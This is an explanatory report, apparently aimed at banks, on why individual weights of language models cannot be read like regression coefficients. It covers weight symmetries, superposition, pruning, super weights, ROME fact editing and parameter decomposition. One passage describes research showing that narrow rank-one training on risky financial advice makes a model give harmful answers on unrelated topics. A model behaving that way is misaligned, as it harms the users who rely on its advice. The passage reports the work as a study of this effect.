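Rescaling is a special case of a more general change. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that one can mix all the numbers a head passes on with any invertible matrix without changing the model's output, as long as one undoes the mixing in the output matrix. For a head that passes on 128 numbers, the mixing matrix has 16,384 entries, and nearly any choice of them makes it invertible. The matrices that determine how much attention each token gets allow the same kind of mixing in the standard attention formula.

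Feed-forward layers allow a different kind of change, because their neurons have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the layer's output the same. A layer with 3,072 neurons allows 3,072! orders, a number with 9,382 digits. Shuffling the rows of a scorecard also leaves every score unchanged, and the scorecard stays readable because each row keeps its label. Neurons have no labels, so an analyst who compares two trained models can't assume that neuron 1,204 in one corresponds to neuron 1,204 in the other. She can still study a neuron within one model, because that doesn't depend on the order.

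Some activation functions also allow a feed-forward neuron's weights to be rescaled. If the function sets negative numbers to zero, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, because max(0, 2z) = 2 × max(0, z). With GELU, a smoother function common in language models, neurons can be reordered but not rescaled, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025).

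The same paper describes a more far-reaching change, which is to rotate the vectors that pass from layer to layer, like turning the grid on a map, and correct every matrix that uses them. This changes nearly every weight but leaves the model's answers the same. It also explains why nobody could say what a unit of h₁, the first number in the final vector, means. In a rotated copy of the model, h₁ would be a mixture of all the numbers in the old vector, and the copy would still give the same answers.

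Some ways of changing the weights without changing the model's output exist only when the weights have particular values. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that if two neurons are identical, one can redistribute their outgoing weights as long as the sum stays the same. Outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.1 have the same effect as 0.3 and 0.3, or 2.6 and −2. The lender that entered card utilisation twice had the same problem.

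Such overlap was accidental in the lender's model, and the lender could fix it by dropping an input. Without such overlap, the data usually determine a regression's coefficients. Their size still depends on units, since the coefficient for income is a thousand times larger when income is measured in thousands of euros instead of euros. Readers can find that unit in the documentation, but they can't look up a unit for n because no one ever chose one.

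More data wouldn't make the weights readable as coefficients, because no amount of text can distinguish between two sets of weights that produce the same output for every input. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of explaining deep neural networks to their having more parameters than data points. That description doesn't fit language models well, because companies often train them on more tokens than they have weights.

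A convention could remove some of this ambiguity. For networks that use the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, researchers have proved that under certain conditions the network's behaviour determines all its weights except for the order of the neurons and some signs. Analysts could then agree to list the neurons by size and to make certain weights positive. Zhao and colleagues report that networks with the max function can have other, less obvious ways to change the weights without changing the network's behaviour, which makes a complete convention harder to find. Even with a complete convention, the analyst would know only that 0.37 was the unique value of that weight, and she still wouldn't know what it multiplies.

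### Standard errors and significance tests

A standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies between samples, means little for a single weight. Suppose a company trains a small language model ten times, each time on new texts, and records the weight in row 5, column 9 of one matrix. A different neuron may end up in row 5 each time, so the spread of the ten numbers is a poor measure of how precisely the data determine anything.

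Signs cause a similar problem. In half of the runs, the head from the earlier example might have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and in the other half −0.4 and −0.6. The head computes the same function in every run, but its first weight averages zero, so a significance test would find no evidence that it differs from zero. Bayesian statisticians, who calculate how plausible each set of parameter values is given the data, have the same problem. The resulting distribution has many separate peaks that all represent the same function, which makes it harder to interpret, as Zhao and colleagues note.

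The textbook formula for the standard error fails for a related reason. It relies on how quickly the fit gets worse as a coefficient moves away from its best value. If one weight in the head goes up while its partner goes down in proportion, the fit doesn't get worse, so the data don't limit how far the two weights can move and the formula gives no finite standard error.

A p-value also requires a hypothesis to test. In a regression, a true coefficient of zero means that its input adds nothing to the prediction once the other inputs are known. A value of zero for the weight in row 5, column 9 does not correspond to any comparable claim about the world.

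Analysts can still put a margin of error on results that don't depend on how the weights are arranged. If a model classifies 90% of 2,000 randomly chosen loan files correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 88.7% to 91.3%. They can also calculate an interval for the average effect of removing a neuron over a sample of texts. These intervals apply only to the model as trained and don't measure how much the results would differ after a second training run.

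### Several meanings in one number

A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts share dimensions.

The argument for why a network would do this fits into a single number. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of two features and one activation. Let f₁ be 1 if a text mentions late payments and 0 otherwise, let f₂ be 1 if the text is a recipe, and let the activation be

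h = f₁ − f₂

A later layer can recover the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). This fails only when a recipe mentions late payments, because h is then zero and both features seem to be absent. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, both occur together in one text in 10,000. Using h only for late payments would miss every recipe, or one text in 100. Sharing h produces one-fiftieth as many errors, even though it misses two features each time it fails. Sharing helps most when features are rare, and the advantage disappears when each occurs in half of all texts.

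Suppose that a later weight multiplies h by 0.3 and adds the result to some score. The weight raises the score by 0.3 for late payments and lowers it by 0.3 for recipes. Both statements are exact, but an analyst who knew only the first would be badly misled about the weight's effect.

With two activations, a network can store three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First activation | Second activation |
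|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither activation represents a single feature, so a later layer combines both to recover a feature. It multiplies each activation by the matching component of the feature's direction, adds the products and sets a negative sum to zero. If only A is present, the sums for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so A is recovered in full and the other two are set to zero. If A and B are both present, each is recovered at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were.

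Spaces with more dimensions can hold many more directions that barely overlap. Among three directions in a plane, some pair must overlap by at least 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of only about 0.016, although a real arrangement may not get that low.

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues found arrangements like these in small networks they had trained. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), this showed that superposition occurs in at least some situations. It is less certain whether superposition explains the neurons of large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, still calls it a hypothesis.

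The main reason to doubt superposition is that neurons can respond to several features even when there is no shortage of neurons. If two features each have their own neuron and their directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still don't overlap, and rotating back separates them perfectly. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which such neurons emerged even though there were enough neurons for every feature. In support of superposition, researchers have extracted millions of features from language models, and changing some of them changes what the model writes. But the extraction methods can find readable features even where there is no superposition, so their success doesn't settle whether language models use it.

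Some recent results suggest that individual neurons are more useful than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They ranked neurons by their influence on the choice between singular and plural, kept the top ones and set all other feed-forward neurons to their average activation. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, which is about as few as the researchers needed with features from one of the extraction methods.

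The researchers needed about 100 times as many units when they examined the numbers that leave the feed-forward layer instead of the neurons inside it. They suspect this is because the activation function works on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. The numbers that leave the layer have no such status, and any rotation of them is as good as another.

But neurons don't explain everything. Shilov and colleagues searched 10 million texts for groups of up to 128 neurons that regularly work together and found thousands, for tasks such as closing brackets, adding numbers and choosing between "is" and "are". These groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of new texts, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. The remaining texts may involve computations spread over many more neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

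Knowing what a neuron does also doesn't explain its individual weights. An analyst may be confident that a neuron promotes words starting with a vowel, but each incoming weight multiplies one number in a vector whose coordinate axes are arbitrary. Only the full set of weights determines which texts activate the neuron.

Even a small network can have superposition, as the examples with one and two activations show. It depends on how many concepts there are for each dimension. Barez and colleagues think that ordinary designs permit superposition but that neural networks can avoid it.

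### No named inputs and no single outcome

A language model that processes an applicant's letter takes tokens as input and has no separate variable for late payments. The token "late" may appear in "two late payments", "I have never been late" or "my late husband's account". The same weights process it each time, and only the surrounding tokens distinguish the three cases.

Some weights do have a name on one side. One row of the table that converts tokens into vectors belongs to "late", and one row of the last matrix produces the score for "late" as the next token. But each row can contain thousands of numbers, and the same numbers have to serve all three uses of the word. The matrices in between, which contain most of a large model's weights, have no names on either side.

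The output is equally hard to define. A language model may express a refusal as "declined", as "not approved" or in a polite paragraph that contains neither phrase. Someone has to decide which texts count as a refusal before anyone can state how a weight affects the decision.

The model's answer also depends on chance. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, a random draw selects the next word from the most likely candidates, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Suppose that after "I recommend that this application be" the model gives "approved" a probability of 55% and "declined" 45%, and that changing a weight lowers the probability of "approved" to 52%. In 1,000 runs, the analyst should expect 520 approvals instead of 550. But two sets of 1,000 runs often differ by 20 or more even when the model is unchanged, so she could easily miss the effect. If she has access to the probabilities,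 she can compare 55% with 52% directly. This works for one token, but each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference can change everything that follows.

A bank can remove much of this problem by asking the model for a yes or no and recording the probability of "yes". This gives a single outcome, which can be expressed as log-odds, but the letter is still a sequence of tokens.

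These difficulties come from the task rather than the model's size. Even a language model with a few hundred weights would have them, whereas a huge neural network that estimates loan defaults from a table of credit data would not.

### How much is due to size?

The number of weights alone doesn't make GPT-3 unreadable. Reading all 175 billion at one per second, without a break, would take about 5,500 years, but a computer can sort, search and add them up in much less time, and people don't read long tables from start to finish. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention a theory that people can understand only about seven rules at once, but a scorecard with a dozen inputs exceeds that limit and is still readable.

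Comparing models of different sizes and kinds separates the difficulty of counting from the rest.

| Model | Effects depend on other parts | Weights not unique | Several meanings in one number | No named inputs or single outcome | Too many parameters to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with a million distinct inputs | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Neural network with two neurons, for credit data | Yes | Yes | Possible | No | No |
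| Language model with a few hundred weights | Yes | Yes | Possible | Yes | No |
| Language model with billions of weights | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes | Yes |

Size makes the other problems worse. Even sixty on-off neurons allowed too many combinations to list as equations, and the six layers that contain the "an" neurons have 86,016 neurons in total.

A bank shouldn't expect a smaller language model to have readable weights. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model with four layers and 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and had to search for units other than the weights before they could describe its parts.

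### Exact numbers in the wrong units

Some researchers are more hopeful. Anyone who has a language model's file can see all its weights, which are as exact as a regression's coefficients, and can repeat the whole calculation with them. On this view, nothing is hidden, but single weights are the wrong units to read, much as single letters are the wrong units for understanding a contract.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network would be perfectly accurate, but needlessly long and made of parts that have several meanings. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in small adjustments to many weights across several layers. No single weight would contain the fact, but the adjustments together would form one component. Removing them should change the network's answer to a question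 about the sky without affecting its output on unrelated text.

A larger unit can be better defined than its parts, as in the attention head. Doubling 0.4 and halving 0.6 changed both weights but left their product at 0.24.

An analyst can extend the product so that it starts with one token and ends with another. Barez and colleagues show that a token's vector at any layer is its starting vector plus everything that the layers have added so far. For a head in the first layer, the analyst can therefore multiply the starting vector for "late" by the value matrix, then by the output matrix, and then by the row for "fee" in the last matrix. Ignoring the steps that keep the vectors at a standard length, the result is the amount that the head adds directly to the score for "fee" when it gives its full attention to "late". Rescaling, mixing and rotation do not change this number. It resembles a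 coefficient more closely than any single weight does. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion such numbers for every head, and they do not include the effects of later layers on the head's output.

The hopeful view assumes that useful units exist. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that one would first have to accept that networks beyond toy examples have such underlying mechanisms. People also might not be able to name the units, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network may rely on concepts for which people have no natural description. An analyst might find a unit that is exact and behaves consistently, and still be unable to describe it in a report to a supervisor.

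Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also write that even when a company publishes a model's weights, the model's future behaviour and limits remain hard to assess. Banks that use a language model through a supplier's online service often don't have the weights, so better units of analysis would help them only if the supplier analysed the model or gave someone else access to the weights.

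## What happens when individual weights of a language model are changed?

An analyst can see what a regression coefficient does by raising it slightly and running the regression again, though she could also work out the result from the formula. Anyone who has a language model's file can change a weight in the same way, but to find out the effect, they have to run the altered model on a large amount of text and measure what happens.

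The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, so lower is better. Researchers also give altered models multiple-choice and maths tests, which sometimes lead to a very different verdict.

### Rounding and removing weights

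Changing most single weights hardly affects a language model's predictions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set weights in the feed-forward layers of four small models to zero, one at a time. In the two ordinary models, hardly any of the sampled weights changed the average of −ln p by as much as 0.0001, which would change perplexity by 0.01%.

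Companies compress language models by rounding their weights, which works because the many small errors mostly cancel out. A model file often uses 16 bits for each weight, which allows about 65,000 different values. Compression can reduce this to 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. If the weights in one block of a matrix range from −0.30 to 0.45, sixteen evenly spaced values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.35. The same rounding in a scorecard would visibly change people's points.

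Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, found that the vast majority of parameters have very little effect on performance, while a small subset has a large effect. They kept that subset at high precision and rounded the rest. They report that the chatbot Vicuna-1.5, with an average of about 3 bits per weight, was competitive with the 16-bit original.

Removing weights is more drastic than rounding them. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed half the weights from most of the matrices of OPT-175B, then one of the largest models anyone could download.

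| Weights removed from OPT-175B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.35 | 70.3% |
| Half, starting with the smallest | about 43,000 | 31.1% |
| Half, chosen by SparseGPT | 8.21 | 70.5% |

When the researchers also rounded the remaining weights to 4 bits, perplexity was 8.29. Smaller models were affected more, with perplexity rising from 27.7 to 36.9 in the version with 125 million parameters and from 12.5 to 13.5 in the one with 2.7 billion.

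SparseGPT works on one layer at a time and treats it as a set of regressions, in which the layer's inputs on some sample text predict its outputs. The damage from removing a weight w, after the best adjustment of the other weights, is

damage = w² / d

where d comes from the inverse of a matrix computed from the layer's inputs. It is large when other inputs carry nearly the same information. Statisticians use the same ratio for regression coefficients: divided by the variance of the errors, it is the square of the coefficient's t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Here it only measures how well the layer could manage without the weight.

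SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights when it deletes others, so its result shows that a model can perform about as well with half its weights, but some of the deleted weights may have contributed to the original model's output. Similarly, the lender that entered card utilisation twice, with coefficients of −0.01 and −0.01, could delete one and change the other to −0.02 without affecting anyone's score, even though the deleted coefficient had contributed to the scores.

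*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) answers part of this objection with a method that leaves the remaining weights unchanged. It removes the weights for which size times typical input activation is smallest. For example, it would remove a weight of 0.5 that usually multiplies an activation of 0.2 before a weight of 0.1 that usually multiplies an activation of 50. The method performed competitively with one that adjusts weights intensively, which would be hard to explain if most of the deleted weights had been important.

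### One number that wrecks the text

A few weights are exceptions. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, and the model wrote gibberish. The weight is in row 3968, column 7003 of the last matrix of an early feed-forward layer.

| Weights set to zero in Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
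| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| The super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and made a comma about ten times as likely.

Yu and colleagues traced how this happens. One neuron in the layer has an unusually large activation. The super weight multiplies this activation, and the product is added to one position of the token's vector, which then contains an enormous number. Later layers only add to the vector, so the number stays there through the rest of the model. Its size and position are the same for every prompt.

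Restoring the enormous number by hand, without restoring the super weight, raised average accuracy from 35.1% to 50.1%. The loss of that number therefore accounts for only part of the damage, and perhaps less than these figures suggest, because two of the seven scores after the repair may be copying errors. Those two match the intact model's scores to the second decimal place, while the other five are still far below.

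Later work connects this weight to the start of the text. Many attention heads direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes a neuron, number 7890 in layer 1, that responds strongly only to the first token and passes its signal mainly to position 2533 of the vector. Yu and colleagues list the same coordinates for the super weight of Llama 2 7B, so both papers are probably describing the same weight.

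### Do other models have super weights?

Yu and colleagues found super weights in several model families, with at most six in each model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test by zeroing the weights at the known positions in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000.

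They also zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, including Gemma 2 9B, and saw no effect. The paper concludes that the phenomenon isn't universal. But the five models may have super weights that aren't among their two largest weights. In Llama-7B, removing thousands of very large weights was also harmless, and Yu and colleagues had found the super weight by looking for spikes in the activations, not by its size.

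Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each feed-forward layer contains many separate networks, called experts, and only a few of them are used for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that removing ten experts from DeepSeek-R1 cut its average score on five difficult tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, while removing randomly chosen experts left it at 75.5%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts were critical in this way.

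Wesel (2025) reports in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, that zeroing just one of the many weights in each of those three Qwen3 experts made the model incoherent. Three other mixture-of-experts models still wrote normally after the same change. Wesel suggests that their training spreads work more evenly across the experts, but hasn't tested this.

A larger group of weights can also be critical. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, rank weights by

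score = −weight × gradient

where the gradient is how fast the model's error grows as the weight increases. Zeroing about 1,500 of the weights with extreme scores, roughly one in two million, brought Llama 3.2 3B close to zero on most of their tests. Choosing the same number by size alone or by gradient alone did far less damage. Most of the weights they chose are in the last layers, whereas super weights are mostly in early ones, so there seems to be more than one way to break a model.

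In the insurer's formula, the same score, coefficient times gradient, is b₁x₁, because the estimate grows by x₁ for each unit added to b₁. For a driver with 30,000 kilometres, that is 12 × 30 = 360 euros, exactly what distance contributes to the estimate. In a language model, the score only approximates the effect of a small percentage change in the weight, so it may not match the effect of removing the weight, which is a change of 100%.

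How critical a part looks also depends on the test. Removing OLMo-7B's two super weights raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but the model still answered 60.5% of four-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Removing DeepSeek-R1's ten critical experts raised its perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2, but its score on a mathematics competition fell from 79% to zero.

### Rewriting a stored fact

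Researchers also change weights to alter one particular answer. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It first looks for the place where the model seems to retrieve a fact, with a procedure called causal tracing:

1. The researchers run the model on a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save all its activations.
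2. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved activation, and record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name, stood out. ROME treats the second matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table. The activations of the layer's neurons at that token are the key k, and what the layer adds to the token's vector is the value, Wk. The researchers search for a new value v that makes the model answer "Paris", say, and then replace W with

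W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The new matrix maps k exactly to v. C measures which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, and using it reduces the correction's effect on common keys.

If one row of W has just two weights, 2 and 1, and the key is (0.8, 0.6), the row's output is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. To raise it to 3.2, leaving C aside, the method adds 0.8 to the first weight and 0.6 to the second. Neither weight contains the fact before or after the edit. The output for the key (−0.6, 0.8), which doesn't overlap with the first key, stays at −0.4, but the output for (1, 0), which overlaps with it considerably, rises from 2 to 2.8. An edit meant for one subject can therefore affect others with similar keys.

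In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where causal tracing located a fact didn't predict the layer where editing would work best. This challenges the inference that a successful edit confirms that tracing found where the model keeps the fact. They point out that a successful edit at the located place doesn't show that one has to edit there, or that it is the best place to edit.

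This is less surprising given that layers add to a shared vector. Suppose layer 6 adds 5 to the score for "Seattle" after "Space Needle". An editor can change the answer by changing layer 6, or by leaving it alone and making layer 10 subtract 5 from "Seattle" and add 5 to "Paris" for the same key. An edit therefore only requires a matrix that can still change the outcome, which need not be in the layer where tracing finds the activations that carry the fact through a noisy run.

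Subramanian and colleagues found a similar gap between weights that are important and weights that are useful to change. When they trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B on science questions, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, though they ran that comparison only once. They call the 100 weights super weights, but OLMo-1B has only two known super weights, so nearly all of the 100 were simply large.

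### Small changes with broad effects

ROME's correction is rank-one, so two lists of numbers determine the whole change to the matrix. The change to the weight in row i and column j is bᵢaⱼ, the product of one number from each list. In a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, 10,000 numbers determine 25 million changes.

For activations h, such a change adds

(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …) × b

to the matrix's output. The sum in brackets is a single number that depends on the text, and the model adds that many copies of the fixed vector b. This has the form of a regression term, a measured quantity times a fixed effect, although neither has a name.

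In 2025, researchers used rank-one changes to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses the same kind of set-up to study how robust the phenomenon is. It keeps the original weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct frozen and trains only the two lists for a rank-one change on risky financial advice. Such training also leads to harmful answers on subjects other than finance.

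A change of this kind can be large even though it has few trained numbers. The experiment uses a scaling factor of 256 for the rank-one change, compared with 64 for a version of rank 32. The vector b is also added to the running total that every later layer takes as input, so it can affect many different computations. If a bank adapts a model to its own loan letters this way, it therefore can't infer from the small number of trained parameters that the model behaves as before on everything else.

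In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5 with about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by adjusting 13 numbers that fit into 26 bytes. The method needed reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training on worked examples took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

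*How Low Can You Go* (2026) explains that each of the 13 numbers multiplies a set of fixed random matrices, and that all the adapted parts of the model share these numbers. The numbers are therefore not individual weights, and changing one shifts weights throughout the model. Together they take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold the rules of arithmetic, so the training presumably made the model use abilities it already had. An auditor could read all 13 values and still not know what any of them does.

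### Importance and meaning

All these tests measure how much a part matters, but that doesn't explain a decision. The three-input credit model from the scorecard example shows why. Its intercept is 3.7. Setting it to zero would take 107 points off every score, so even an applicant with the best value on every input would fail, with 538 points against a pass mark of 575. By the standard of the super weight experiment, the intercept is the most important parameter. Yet the lender never gives it as a reason for a refusal, because it is the same for everyone and cancels out when the lender compares two applicants.

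The super weight seems to work partly like an intercept, since the enormous number it produces is the same for every prompt. If a language model refuses someone a loan, zeroing the super weight will change that answer, but it will also change the model's answers for every other applicant and its responses to unrelated prompts, such as a request for a recipe.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to interpret single weights by finding when each one matters. After zeroing a weight, they found the tokens whose predictions changed most and had a language model write a short rule describing them. For one weight, these tokens were words such as "called" and "shouted". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. They counted the rule as a good description only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the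 rule covered no more than half of the text.

In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model, 12% of the sampled weights passed on the text the rules came from, but only 0.4% passed reliably on ten fresh samples. This share was 1.5% in the other ordinary model, and 10% to 15% in two models whose training had forced nearly all weights to zero. So a description of a weight can look convincing on the text it came from and fail on new text. Even a rule that passes describes only when the weight matters, not what it contributes in those cases.

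Testing weights one at a time is also limited because their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect. Datta and colleagues prove that the effects approximately add up for sufficiently small percentage changes. The effect of removing several weights, however, depends on how they interact. The table shows three ways in which two weights could jointly add 0.24 to a score.

| How the two weights combine | Loss without the first | Loss without the second | Loss without both |
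|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add: 0.14 + 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| One multiplies the other: 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Either is enough: the larger of 0.24 and 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

Only the case in the first row behaves like a regression. In the second row, the losses from removing each part separately add up to twice the loss from removing them together, and in the third they add up to zero. The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" resemble the third row, since removing any one of them had almost no effect.

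*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case in a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers asked the model for the capital of France and switched off three neurons one after another, keeping the earlier ones off. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after the first, 46% after the second and 0.0005% after the third. The second step lowered the log-odds by 1.2 and the third by about 12. The researchers interpret this as a collapse that only the combination causes. But they give figures for only one order, so the third neuron might cause most of the drop by itself. Switching off that neuron alone would test this.

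Such checks are feasible for three neurons, which have seven possible combinations. A model with 7 billion weights has about 25 billion billion pairs of weights, and testing every pair would still miss any effect that appears only when three weights are changed together.

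## Can the weights of a language model be made readable?

Reading weights one at a time explains little, and testing every combination is impossible. Researchers have therefore looked for other units to study. Some split the weights of a trained model into simpler pieces, while others replace its layers with an approximation that is easier to follow. Developers can also train a new model that has mostly zero weights, or one that bases its output on named concepts.

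### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Suppose a weight matrix turns two activations, h₁ and h₂, into two outputs:

first output = 0.37h₁ + 0.33h₂

second output = 0.09h₁ − 0.37h₂

The same matrix is the sum of two pieces:

piece 1 = (0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂) × (0.5, −0.2)

piece 2 = (0.7h₁ − 0.7h₂) × (0.1, 0.3)

Each piece computes one number from the activations, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the output. ROME's corrections had the same rank-one form. The weight 0.37 is the sum of 0.30 from piece 1 and 0.07 from piece 2.

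If h₁ and h₂ are both 1, piece 2 has a reading of zero and piece 1 produces the whole output. If they are 0.8 and −0.6, piece 1 has a reading of zero and piece 2 produces the whole output. Suppose the first pattern occurs in texts about late payments and the second in recipes. An analyst could then describe each piece separately, whereas the model uses all four weights for both subjects.

A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so arithmetic alone doesn't single out these two pieces. Parameter decomposition methods look for a sum in which the model needs only a few simple pieces to process each text.

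In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces that can each extend over the whole network. Storing one piece takes as much memory as storing the model. Stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced in June 2025, uses rank-one pieces of single matrices, which take far less memory, and removes pieces at random to find out which ones matter. Researchers tested both methods mainly on toy networks.

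### Finding out which pieces a text needs

The version that Bushnaq and colleagues released in April 2026 is called adversarial parameter decomposition. Researchers at the company Goodfire led the work, and they applied the method to a complete, though small, language model. It works as follows:

1. The software writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, which leaves room for concepts that share dimensions.
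2. A second neural network looks at the model's activations and gives every piece an importance score between 0 and 1 at each token. A score of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that it can do without it.
3. The software tests these scores by weakening pieces. A piece with a score of 0.6 may run at any strength from 60% to 100%, and a piece with a score of 0 at any strength from 0% to 100%. The model's predictions should hardly change.
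4. Nobody could test every combination of strengths, so the software draws some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.
5. Training adjusts the pieces and the scoring network together. It rewards predictions that stay close to the original model's in both kinds of test. Penalties push the scores down, discourage pieces that a great many tokens need, and keep the remainder small.

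The worst-case search in step 4 is the main addition to the 2025 method. The combination of pieces removed matters because their effects can cancel. Suppose piece A adds 2 to the score for "approved" and piece B subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary in a test that only removed them together. Removing A alone lowers the score by 2, which shows that the model was using it.

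Testing combinations also rules out pieces that have nothing to do with how the model works. For example, one could build a lookup table by inventing a separate piece for each training text that reproduces the model's answer to that text on its own. Each piece would give the right answer with all the others off, but turning some of the others partly on would spoil it.

The penalty on frequent use has the opposite effect, favouring separate pieces for unrelated jobs. A piece that is fully needed for 2,000 tokens adds 2,000 × log₂ 2,001, or about 21,900, to the penalty. Two pieces that are each fully needed for 1,000 tokens add about 19,900 together. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs that some pieces did one job when their reading was positive and an unrelated job when it was negative, like the activation that stood for both late payments and recipes in the earlier example.

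### Results on a small model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use at the end of training. The model needs an average of 205 pieces at each token position, about 2% of those in use.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on and the rest left out. The loss is the average of −ln p, from which we can calculate perplexity. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

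| Pieces switched on | Loss | Perplexity | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82% |
| Random strengths, as allowed by the scores | 2.84 | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 12% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8% |

Together, the pieces reproduce the model almost perfectly, but using only the few selected by the scores for each token raises the loss from 2.71 to 3.02. The original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, so an explanation that uses only the selected pieces misses much of what the model learned later.

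The worst-case tests are more worrying. They measure how far the weakened model's predictions diverge from the original's, with zero meaning identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The search could weaken pieces only as far as their scores allowed, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces matter a great deal.

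Bushnaq and colleagues would like the method to withstand stronger searches, but they don't think it should have to withstand all of them. A search that combines thousands of pieces can add up tiny effects that would never matter in practice. They don't know which searches the method should have to withstand.

Many of the pieces are easy to describe. In the second layer's attention matrices, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be". Together they detect phrases such as "it is", though they also connect an "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Most attention pieces span several heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of each piece.

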